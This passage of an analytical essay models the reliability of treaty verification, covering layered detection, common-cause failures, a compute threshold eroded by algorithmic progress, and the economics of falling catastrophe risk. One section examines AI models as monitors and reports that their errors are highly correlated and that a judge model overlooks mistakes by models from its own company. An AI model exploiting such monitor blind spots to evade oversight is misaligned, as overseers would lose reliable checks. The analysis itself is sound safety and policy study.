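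Compensation may be the most useful remedy, because it can punish a suspect without suspending the agreement. In *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Demougin and Fishman change the cartel model so that firms sell different products and can pay one another. Under a technical condition, these payments can produce the efficient outcome, since they move money between firms without reducing the total, whereas a price war hurts every firm. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, the firms cannot single out a suspect.

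Arms inspectors usually know whose base or factory caused an alarm, so a treaty could make the suspected party give up part of its quota or accept extra inspections for a few years. A powerful state might not accept such a penalty if it knew it was innocent. The penalty would also have to outweigh the gain from cheating.

Shortening the gaps is more complicated, because a long suspension may be part of what deters cheating. Parties should therefore first remove delays that deter nobody. Green and Porter's firms know in advance when cooperation will resume, while governments whose treaty has collapsed usually have to negotiate a new one. A treaty could set an end date for any suspension and require the parties to keep their inspectors employed and their equipment in place, so that the necessary skills don't disappear. According to a 2026 issue brief from the Atlantic Council, an American think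 tank, much of the US government's practical knowledge of negotiating, ratifying and verifying arms control has already vanished.

States can also make the gaps between agreements less dangerous by keeping part of the old one. Deep Cuts, an arms control research project, reports that Russia proposed to observe New START's numerical limits for at least a year after the treaty expired, though without its monitoring. President Trump said the idea sounded good. An unmonitored limit is weak protection, but it gives each side a reason not to build up immediately.

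The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a stronger interim agreement. It would keep the treaty's limits on launchers and warheads and resume data exchanges, and each side would expose its weapons so that the other could count them by satellite. Because no inspectors would have to enter the other country, the agreement might survive a quarrel that made visits impossible. Satellites would be much less useful for detecting violations indoors.

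The effects of these remedies multiply. In the original example, with a 50-year agreement and a five-year gap, halving each gap or doubling the life of each agreement would reduce the average hazard from about 2% to 1.1% a century. If each factor improved tenfold, so that agreements lasted 500 years, gaps lasted six months and the hazard outside agreements were 2% a century, the average would fall to about 0.002%, well below the stricter target. No arms control agreement has yet lasted anywhere near 500 years.

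## Adding independent checks, and finding the failures they share

Inspectors with a single instrument can miss fewer violations only by accepting more false alarms, or vice versa. They can reduce both by combining several *layers*, means of detection that could each reveal a violation without the others. For example, one layer might be satellite photographs and another might be informants inside a weapons programme.

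### What independent layers could achieve

If inspectors act on an alarm from any layer, a violation escapes only when every layer misses it. If the layers also fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Two layers that each miss 10% of violations together miss 1%, and six miss one in a million. These figures, and later ones in this section without a named source, are illustrative. With 0.4 attempted violations a century and a 5% chance of catastrophe after each one that escapes detection, one such layer leaves a hazard of 0.2% a century, and three leave 0.002%.

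Any fixed number of layers still leaves a floor under the hazard, so a permanent exit requires the number to keep growing. Eubanks shows that it can grow slowly. He imagines a file on a hard drive that has a chance q of failing each year. The owner adds one drive a year, keeps each in a separate place and replaces any that fail, so there are n drives in year n. The owner loses the file only if all of them fail in the same year, which has probability qⁿ. The chance of keeping the file forever is therefore

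P = (1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…

The yearly hazards q, q², q³, … add up to q/(1 − q), which is finite, so P is above zero. If each drive fails half the time, P is 28.9%.

The same formula describes a verification regime that adds one layer each century and faces one attempted violation each century, assuming any successful violation would end humanity. Humanity's chance of lasting forever would be 28.9% if each layer missed half of all violations, and 89% if each missed 10%.

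One new layer a century is more than the finite-sum test requires. Suppose that attempts come at a steady rate and that the chance of a success ending in catastrophe stays the same, so the hazard is proportional to the combined miss rate. If each layer misses a fraction m, then n(t) layers together miss m^n(t). Let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of time:

n(t) = k × ln t / ln(1/m).

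The combined miss rate is then

m^n(t) = exp(−n(t) × ln(1/m)) = exp(−k × ln t) = t^(−k),

and its integral over all future time is finite only if k exceeds 1. (Rounding down to a whole number of layers multiplies the miss rate by at most 1/m, which doesn't affect the result.) If the number of attempts grew in proportion to time, k would have to exceed 2.

When m is 10%, the formula requires k new layers each time the regime's age in centuries grows tenfold. With k = 2, the regime needs two layers after ten centuries, four after 100 and only eight after 10,000 (a million years). If there is one attempt a century and each success has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, this schedule gives humanity a 95% chance of surviving forever, counting from the end of the first century. With k = 1.1, the chance is 61%. With k = 1, catastrophe is eventually certain, though humanity still has a 63% chance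 of surviving the first 10,000 centuries.

If layers really failed independently, then, a permanent exit would be surprisingly cheap.

### Common-cause failures

A *common-cause failure* is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components together. For n layers that each miss a fraction m of violations, this gives

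combined miss rate ≈ [(1 − β)m]ⁿ + βm.

The first term shrinks quickly as the number of layers grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. The table shows the combined miss rate when m is 10%.

| Layers | β = 0 | β = 0.1% | β = 5% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Any larger number | falls towards 0 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

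The values of β in the table cover the range that engineers use. A 37-question checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, runs from about 0.1% for the best design to 30% for the worst. Even at 0.1%, six layers would miss one violation in 10,000, 100 times as many as independent layers would. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary, so these values are only a rough guide.

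In the model, a shared cause always defeats all six layers. This is pessimistic, because a real weakness might defeat only two. But the model also includes shared failures only as accidents, which is optimistic. A government that found a way past all six layers would succeed every time, even if such failures had been extremely rare in tests.

Redundancy is still worth having. In the example with 0.4 attempts a century, a 5% shared fraction lets additional layers cut the hazard from 0.2% to 0.01% a century, which is low enough for a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. Further layers would then barely reduce the hazard. To make that long exit permanent, people would have to keep reducing βm.

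We can find shared failures by looking for what the layers have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the *coupling factor*, the shared property that lets one cause reach several components. Two pressure sensors on the same pipe connection will both fail if solids block it. Giving each sensor its own connection would help, but better sensors would not. Other coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

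A shared need for political permission can also be a coupling factor. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, it stopped sending the treaty's notifications and prevented the resumption of inspections, which had been halted since March 2020. The United States could still observe Russian forces by satellite because that did not require Russia's consent. A regime's designers should therefore ask which layers would still work if a host government expelled every inspector on the same day.

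### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Checks may not fail independently even when they share no equipment or staff. Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

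The researchers then ran one million further tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

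Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied only one application and had not shown the method to be useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents as the programmers. They found 429 joint failures among 48 programs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of all possible groups never failed.

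Two theories explain why separately written programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. But the variance is above zero whenever inputs differ in difficulty, so joint failures are more common than they would be under independence, even if the programmers never communicate.

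This could severely weaken verification. Suppose that 90% of violations are easy to detect, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard to detect, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer then misses 10% of violations on average. Two layers together miss 6.8%, instead of the 1% they would miss if their failures were independent, and six layers miss 3%. A violator who knew which violations were hard to detect would attempt only those, and would get past all six layers 30% of the time.

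Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that teams write using different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which is negative if each method does well where the other does badly. Suppose inspectors pair one of the layers above with a new type of layer that misses 11% of easy violations and only 1% of hard ones. Each layer still misses 10% on average, but together they miss 0.28%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Even a violator who always chose hard violations would escape only 0.82% of the time. Two layers with opposite weaknesses can protect much better than six with the same weakness.

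### AI models as monitors

Having several AI models read the same evidence would be an easy way to add layers, but recent measurements suggest they would share many failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

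AI models also make similar errors when they forecast real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If all the models are equally accurate, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging any number of them is no better than averaging 1.3 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging a large group would be about as good as averaging five independent forecasters.

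Voting therefore recovers only part of the benefit that independence would bring. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain they calculated would occur if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the corresponding gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

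Majority voting can even be worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which is the more relevant figure for inspectors who investigate every alarm. All 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%, so their errors were far from independent. Even if each model had been right only half the time, 15 independent models would all have been wrong on only about 0.003% of questions.

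None of these experiments tested models on detecting treaty violations, and today's strongest models make fewer mistakes than most of the models tested. But greater accuracy alone may not lower the floor. If better training cut each model's miss rate from 10% to 2% but raised the fraction of its errors that are shared from 5% to 25%, βm would stay at 0.5%.

AI monitors could also overlook violations by other AI systems. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. If an inspectorate used one company's model to check that company's other systems, the check would be much less independent.

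### Every route needs its own layers

Layers protect in parallel, because any one of them can expose a violation. The things that inspectors have to check are in series, because a violator needs to get past only one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task for an AI agreement into four goals:

- confirming that developers have described their use of computing power truthfully;
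- confirming that the uses they describe are permitted;
- ruling out undeclared work in known data centres;
- ruling out hidden data centres.

If a violator always takes the least protected route, and the layers on each route are independent, then

miss rate of the regime = largest, over all goals, of the product of the miss rates of the layers that guard that goal.

Suppose inspectors have 20 independent checks, each with a miss rate of 10%. If six checks guard each of three goals and two guard the fourth, the regime misses 1% of violations. If five guard each goal, it misses 0.001%. In the first case, adding checks to the three better-guarded goals would not lower the 1% miss rate. The logarithmic requirement also applies to each goal separately, so a regime with four goals needs four growing sets of checks.

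This is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts something as a complete layer only if it covers all four goals. Some proposals don't fully meet that definition. AI chips that block forbidden work might make hidden data centres harmless, but only if inspectors could find the factories that make chips and perhaps also the older chips without the feature. Inspectors would probably search for these with satellite images and other non-technical methods, so a failure of those methods could defeat the chip layer too.

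The weakest-route rule is an approximation, because a violator might choose a better-guarded route that is cheaper, or split a violation into pieces too small to notice. One remedy is to set the threshold for each goal at half the overall limit, so that two small violations can't add up to a large one unnoticed.

### When extra checks do harm

Extra layers can also make the existing ones worse. After the September 11 attacks led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned of three dangers in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). A new guard may be a traitor who can disable the whole force, guards may work less hard because they expect others to notice an intruder, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported the first two.

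Trusted guards sometimes become the threat. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how officials left Sikh bodyguards in Indira Gandhi's security unit after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of the bodyguards killed her that October.

An extra layer can raise the miss rate. Suppose each layer misses 10% of violations but also brings a 0.1% chance of an insider who can disable all the others. With n layers, the combined miss rate is about 0.1ⁿ + 0.001n. It falls from 10.1% with one layer to 0.4% with three, then rises to 0.6% with six. The best number of layers depends on how much access each layer's staff have to the others, so keeping the layers separate may be more useful than adding another one.

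The danger from reduced effort is harder to estimate. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. By the usual formula for independent guards, a force of two is best, at 84%, and a force of six is worthless. But if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the best force has five guards and is 92% effective. With a factor of 0.95, the force's effectiveness approaches 100%.

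Bunn concludes that nobody can settle the question from first principles and suggests measuring the effect in exercises where mock attackers try to break in. He also points out that larger forces make some protections possible, such as a rule that no one may handle a weapon alone. His argument seems to apply to inspectors too. An intelligence agency might assign fewer people to a treaty if it knew that five other systems were watching, but regular mock violations would reveal the decline, as long as the agency did not know when to expect them.

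However, tests cannot prove that layers are almost perfectly independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make this point about separately written programs that must be extremely reliable. To be 95% confident that six layers together miss no more than one violation in a million, inspectors would have to stage about three million mock violations, with at least one layer catching each one.

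### False alarms and voting rules

More layers also produce more false alarms. If six independent layers each give a false alarm in 1% of years, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. An inspectorate that accused a state after any single alarm would therefore make about six false accusations a century instead of one.

A voting rule can remove most false alarms by requiring several layers to agree. The table assumes that each of six layers misses 10% of violations and gives a false alarm in 1% of years, and that 5% of each kind of error is shared. As in an earlier example, there is one attempted violation a century, and 5% of missed violations end in catastrophe. One false accusation in ten leads to five years without an agreement, a period that carries a 1.1% risk of catastrophe.

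| Alarms needed before an accusation | Miss rate | False accusations per century | Hazard per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.50% | 5.6 | 0.64% |
| 2 of 6 | 0.50% | 0.18 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.60% | 0.05 | 0.04% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.9% | 0.05 | 0.10% |

Requiring a second alarm cuts false accusations by about 97% and hardly changes the miss rate, because shared failures already cause nearly all the misses. One such layer alone would leave a hazard of about 0.6% a century, and if its errors follow a bell curve, adjusting its threshold would lower that only to about 0.5%. Six layers with a sensible voting rule would leave less than a tenth as much hazard, even though their errors are partly shared.

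Voting makes evasion easier in one respect, because if an accusation requires three alarms instead of one, a violator has to defeat only four of the six layers rather than all six. Inspectors can reduce this problem by responding to alarms in stages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an ambiguous finding could lead to a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and then a temporary pause in the use of the suspect computers. A single alarm would then start an inquiry, and only agreement between layers would threaten the treaty.

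### Can digital copies make an institution permanent?

The most ambitious claim for redundancy comes from *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the intellectual work people do) could make institutions so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt them. An institution could store digital copies of its values in many places and use error correction to repair any copy that changed. If this worked for an inspectorate, it would answer the worry that no institution could keep guarding against catastrophe for millions of years.

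Error correction can make the loss of stored information very unlikely. Suppose an institution keeps 21 copies of its instructions, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption every year, and restores them all annually to the majority version. It loses the original only if at least 11 copies become corrupt in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in 100 quadrillion a year, or 3 in 100,000 over a trillion years. The annual risk never reaches zero, but it is far too low to matter, so the three authors are right about random damage to stored information.

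Verification is harder because the errors that matter most are not random damage. If the original instructions omit a way to hide a weapon, error correction will preserve the omission in every copy. Inspectors also have no correct list of hidden weapons to check their findings against, whereas a repair program can compare a damaged file with intact ones. If all the copies run the same AI model on the same evidence, they will usually miss the same violations, so they should count as one layer rather than 21.

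The claim also makes an exception for intelligent action, which includes cheating on a treaty. A government trying to evade inspection could study an unchanging system for as long as it liked, and would need to find only one weakness.

Digital copies could still remove some of the causes of failure in earlier examples, such as inspectors relaxing when cheating becomes rare or a new generation forgetting how verification works.

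## How fast verification must improve

If verification never improves, the hazard stays at or above some fixed level greater than zero, so ending the time of perils permanently requires continual improvement. If the hazard falls by the same percentage every year, the total future risk is finite and easy to calculate.

### The halving-time rule

Let δ₀ be the hazard rate today and T the time it takes to halve. After time t the rate is δ₀ × 2^(−t/T), and adding it up over all future time gives

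total future risk = δ₀ × T/ln 2.

The chance of surviving forever is exp(−δ₀ × T/ln 2). Because 1/ln 2 is about 1.44, the whole future is as dangerous as 1.44 halving times at today's level of risk.

A hazard of 20% a century corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.223 per century. The 20% is illustrative, as are later figures in this section without a named source. If the rate halves every century, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.32, which gives humanity a 72% chance of lasting forever. If the rate halves every five centuries, the chance is 20%, and if it halves every twenty centuries, the chance is about 0.2%.

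For a hazard that halves each century, the earlier table gave a 65% chance of survival rather than 72% because it counted century by century, holding the hazard at 20% for the whole first century before dropping it to 10%. If the hazard declines continuously from the start, the risk in the first century is only about 15%. The gap between the two methods shrinks when the decline is slower, and with a halving time of five centuries it is less than a percentage point.

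Turning the rule around gives the halving time that a chosen chance of permanent survival requires.

| Hazard at the start, per century | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 215 years | 33 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 4,800 years | 730 years | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 48,000 years | 7,300 years | 700 years |

If the hazard starts at 20% a century, it must fall by about 2.1% a year to give a 90% chance of long-term survival. If a new regime immediately cut the hazard to 1% a century, a fall of less than 0.1% a year would be enough. A low starting hazard therefore allows later improvement to be much slower, provided it continues.

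Delay is dangerous because half of future risk falls within the first halving time. If the hazard stayed at 20% for fifty years before starting to halve each century, the chance of lasting forever would drop from 72% to 65%.

Part of the decline in the hazard can come from attempts becoming rarer. The hazard is proportional to both the number of attempts and the miss rate, so small yearly percentage declines in the two roughly add up. If the miss rate falls by 1.1% a year and attempts fall by 1% a year, the hazard falls by about 2.1% a year, as in the example.

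### When cheating gets easier

The same addition works against the inspectors when technology helps violators. Suppose new ways to cheat multiply the hazard at a rate g, while better verification cuts it at a rate λ. The hazard rate after time t is then

δ₀ × exp((g − λ)t),

and the total future risk is δ₀/(λ − g) if λ is greater than g. If the two rates are equal, the hazard stays where it started. Inspectors would then improve every year and catastrophe would still be certain in the end.

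The size of the lead matters too. In the next table, verification alone would halve a 20% hazard every century.

| The threat doubles every | The hazard then | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| (no growth) | halves every century | 72% |
| 4 centuries | halves every 1.3 centuries | 65% |
| 2 centuries | halves every 2 centuries | 53% |
| 1.25 centuries | halves every 5 centuries | 20% |
| 1 century | stays at 20% | 0 |

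Threats may also grow in jumps. Suppose verification halves the hazard every century, but a new technology makes it ten times greater at the end of every fifth century. Verification cuts the hazard 32-fold between jumps, so each cycle still leaves it lower than before, and humanity has a 64% chance of lasting forever. If the jumps came every three centuries, verification would cut the hazard only eightfold between them, and catastrophe would be certain.

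Threat and safeguards both grow more slowly in the earlier example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where the hazard is proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2) and k sets how fast the threat grows. The hazard summed over all time is the starting rate divided by 1 − k if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. If the hazard starts at 20% a century and t counts centuries, the chance of surviving forever is 80% when k is 0, 64% when k is 0.5, 11% when k is 0.9, and zero once k reaches 1. If the threat grew exponentially, safeguards that improved only as a power of time would eventually fall behind, whatever the power.

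The example shows the danger of speeding up technology while safeguards keep to their old schedule, since raising k from below 1 to above 1 makes catastrophe certain. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that speeding up everything together can make humanity safer. If dangers and safeguards advance along a fixed path that leads to safety, moving along it faster leaves less time in each dangerous state. The formula above gives the same result: doubling both g and λ doubles the difference between them and halves the total risk. A slowdown would therefore help verification keep up only if it slowed the threat relative to the safeguards.

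### A threshold that loses its meaning

Limits on AI training show how quickly a changing threat can make a rule outdated. A treaty might require states to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are fairly easy to detect. But each year, better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach the same capability.

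*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of roughly three- or fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

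The table shows the combined effect of these trends on a dangerous capability that costs $100 million in chip time today, if the trends continue for three years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1/8 | $3.8 million |
| Tenfold | 1/1,000 | $30,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 1/125,000 | $240 |

The lower rows may exaggerate what a small, hidden cluster could do, because some efficiency gains are larger in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a newer model design was 6 times as efficient as an older one for tiny training runs, and 26 times as efficient for runs thirty times larger. But a violator could use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

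A violator may not need to train a model, and a limit on training does not restrain people who already have one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

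The parties could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller runs. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Suppose inspectors miss 1% of dangerous runs at first, and the miss rate doubles each year as the runs shrink. Without better methods, they would miss 64% after six years. To stay at 1%, they would have to improve their methods enough each year to cancel the doubling.

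Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, defends compute as a useful warning sign in the near term, but not permanently. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he points out that newer models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, without any new training run. A tenfold yearly fall in compute needs can't continue for centuries, but a few years of it would make a fixed threshold useless, and inspectors might still report perfect compliance with it.

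### How fast real systems improve

Engineers have long records of how complex machines become more reliable. They test a prototype, work out why it failed, change the design and test it again. The National Academies, which advise the American government, trace the standard model of this process to observations that Duane published in 1964. Duane had followed tests of aircraft equipment and found that total failures and total test time formed a straight line on logarithmic scales. In the version that the statistician Crow later developed, the expected number of failures by time t is

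c × t^β,

where c is a constant and β is between 0 and 1 if the machine is improving. The failure rate at time t is then proportional to 1/t^(1 − β).

This kind of improvement fails the finite-sum test. For any positive β, however small, t^β grows without limit, so failures continue indefinitely. A permanent exit would require an exponent 1 − β above 1. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) lists past values of this exponent from 0.27 to 0.64 for missiles and from 0.23 to 0.53 for equipment whose use engineers measure in time or distance.

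Duane believed that 0.5 was a good value for every system, but later data contradicted this. At 0.5, the total test time must quadruple to halve the failure rate. If an existential hazard of 20% a century fell in this way, to 20%/√n in century n, humanity would have a 34% chance of surviving ten centuries and a 2% chance of surviving 100.

Even this may be too hopeful, because engineers leave some causes of failure alone and their repairs only partly work. According to the handbook, a repair removes an average of 70% of the failures a fault causes. If engineers repair the causes of 95% of all failures this effectively, then without a new design the failure rate can never fall below about a third of its initial value (1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335).

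Airlines have had many generations of new designs, and their record is much better. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), who measured deaths per passenger boarding worldwide. The risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, or about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Fortune (2025) reports that the yearly improvement did not slow as flying became safer, though Barnett says people might have expected to reach an "irreducible risk level" by now.

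If the risk kept falling by 7% a year forever, someone who took the same number of flights every year would face a total risk equal to about 14 years of flying at today's level. If an existential hazard started at 20% a century and fell this fast, humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving it forever.

*Flying safer than ever*, by the aviation data company Cirium, reports that the total number of passengers killed has also roughly halved every ten years, to an average of about 137 a year over the five years to 2024. Risk per boarding has therefore fallen much faster than the number of boardings has grown. In the terms used above, λ has stayed well above g. Barnett and Reig Torra also count deliberate attacks, so the improvement they measure does not come only from solving mechanical problems.

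Still, the record covers only about five halvings, while getting from 20% a century to 0.01% would take eleven. Progress has also been uneven. In 2018–2022, the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest group, which puts them about fifty years behind at the usual pace of improvement. Violators would seek out the countries whose inspections had improved least, whereas passengers can avoid the riskiest airlines.

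### Learning when a failure can be final

Both records depend on having failures to learn from. Most missed violations would not end in catastrophe, so inspectors could learn from some of them too, but this kind of learning can't permanently end the time of perils by itself.

Suppose inspectors miss one dangerous violation a century at first, and each miss has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose also that inspectors learn enough from each miss humanity survives to halve the rate of later ones. Humanity then has a 60% chance of surviving the first ten misses, after which the rate is about a thousand times lower. But inspectors improve only after a miss, so the average wait for the next one doubles each time, and ten misses take about 1,000 centuries on average.

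A 60% chance of surviving roughly that long would be a respectable result if only a finite period mattered. But however low the rate of misses gets, another miss always comes eventually, with the same 5% chance of catastrophe. The hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow for the total hazard over all time to stay finite.

Inspectors therefore have to find weaknesses before violators do, by staging violations, studying near misses and borrowing lessons from agreements where a failure would be less serious. But common faults tend to show up first, so later tests usually bring smaller gains, as the National Academies note. Improvement is also specific to the conditions of the test. A machine that engineers have tested and repaired in the cold may do worse when they first test it in the heat, even though it has fewer faults than before. Inspectors who had practised for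 decades against one method of hiding a weapon could likewise do worse when a government first tried another.

### Would societies keep paying?

Steady improvement costs money every year, even during long periods when nothing seems to go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the spending to continue. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more for safety.

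In their model, technology raises both the amount that people could consume and the hazard. A planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. With A for the level of technology, the hazard rate is proportional to

A^a × x^b,

where a and b are positive constants. At first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up more and more, and under the right conditions the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some believe that pollution follows one as countries develop.

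The result depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. A 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one if γ is 1, and less to the rich person if γ is above 1. The planner keeps giving up consumption until the last 1% is worth as much as the safety gained by giving it up. When γ is above 1, that last 1% becomes almost worthless as people grow richer, while the value of humanity's future approaches a fixed level, so the hazard has to fall towards zero. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, and when γ is below 1, it levels off above zero. Humanity therefore has a chance of permanent survival only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it is, and use 1.5 in their simulation.

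In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at nearly 0.2% about 25 years from now, and then declines. This gives humanity a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. The result doesn't assume a planner with special concern for distant generations, because the simulation discounts the future by 2% a year.

The long-run requirements are stricter than the 65% figure implies. With the simulation's inputs, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year, but the share of possible consumption that people enjoy falls by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years. People would keep getting richer while giving up nearly all the consumption they could have had. If they ever refused to give up more than some fixed share, the hazard would start rising again with technology, and catastrophe would be certain.

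The decline also requires endless economic growth. If technology grew by 2% a year for 1,000 years after the peak and then stopped, possible consumption would have multiplied almost 500 million times. The hazard would then stay at roughly 0.3% a century, which gives about a 70% chance of surviving another 100 centuries.

Thorstad considers an earlier version of this argument, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, among the best for the time of perils hypothesis. But *High risk, low reward* raises several objections to it. One is that the hazard in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about existential risk worry about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's new model makes the hazard depend directly on technology. They say in a footnote that they believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism, and on this objection they seem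 to be right.

Thorstad also doubts that moving workers and researchers into safety would reduce the risk enough, since today's methods may be inadequate and new ones can be dangerous themselves. The new model avoids this problem by assuming that b is greater than a. A society that held its consumption constant and spent all its growth on safety could then always lower the hazard. If b were no greater than a, catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero. For a verification regime, assuming that b is greater than a means assuming that spending can improve detection faster than technology improves cheating, which is what a sceptic would dispute.

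The last objection is that real governments don't spend the optimal amount. Safety benefits every country, so each would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to pay for benefits in the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that they assume optimal policy.

How much this matters depends on the kind of neglect. If governments always valued humanity's future at a tenth of the planner's figure, the formulas imply that the long-run hazard would be about six times as high but would fall at the same rate. Humanity would still have a chance of permanent survival, though a smaller one. Neglect that grew over time, or a firm limit on the safety budget, could reduce that chance to zero.

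### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Money may not be enough either, because the parties also have to accept the improved monitoring. Daley argues that a stronger monitor can narrow the range of terms both sides would accept, using the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe applies here too, and AI makes it worse. Software that can find a forbidden run can also use harmless-looking records to infer secrets, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better tools.

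Daley describes a feedback loop:

1. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

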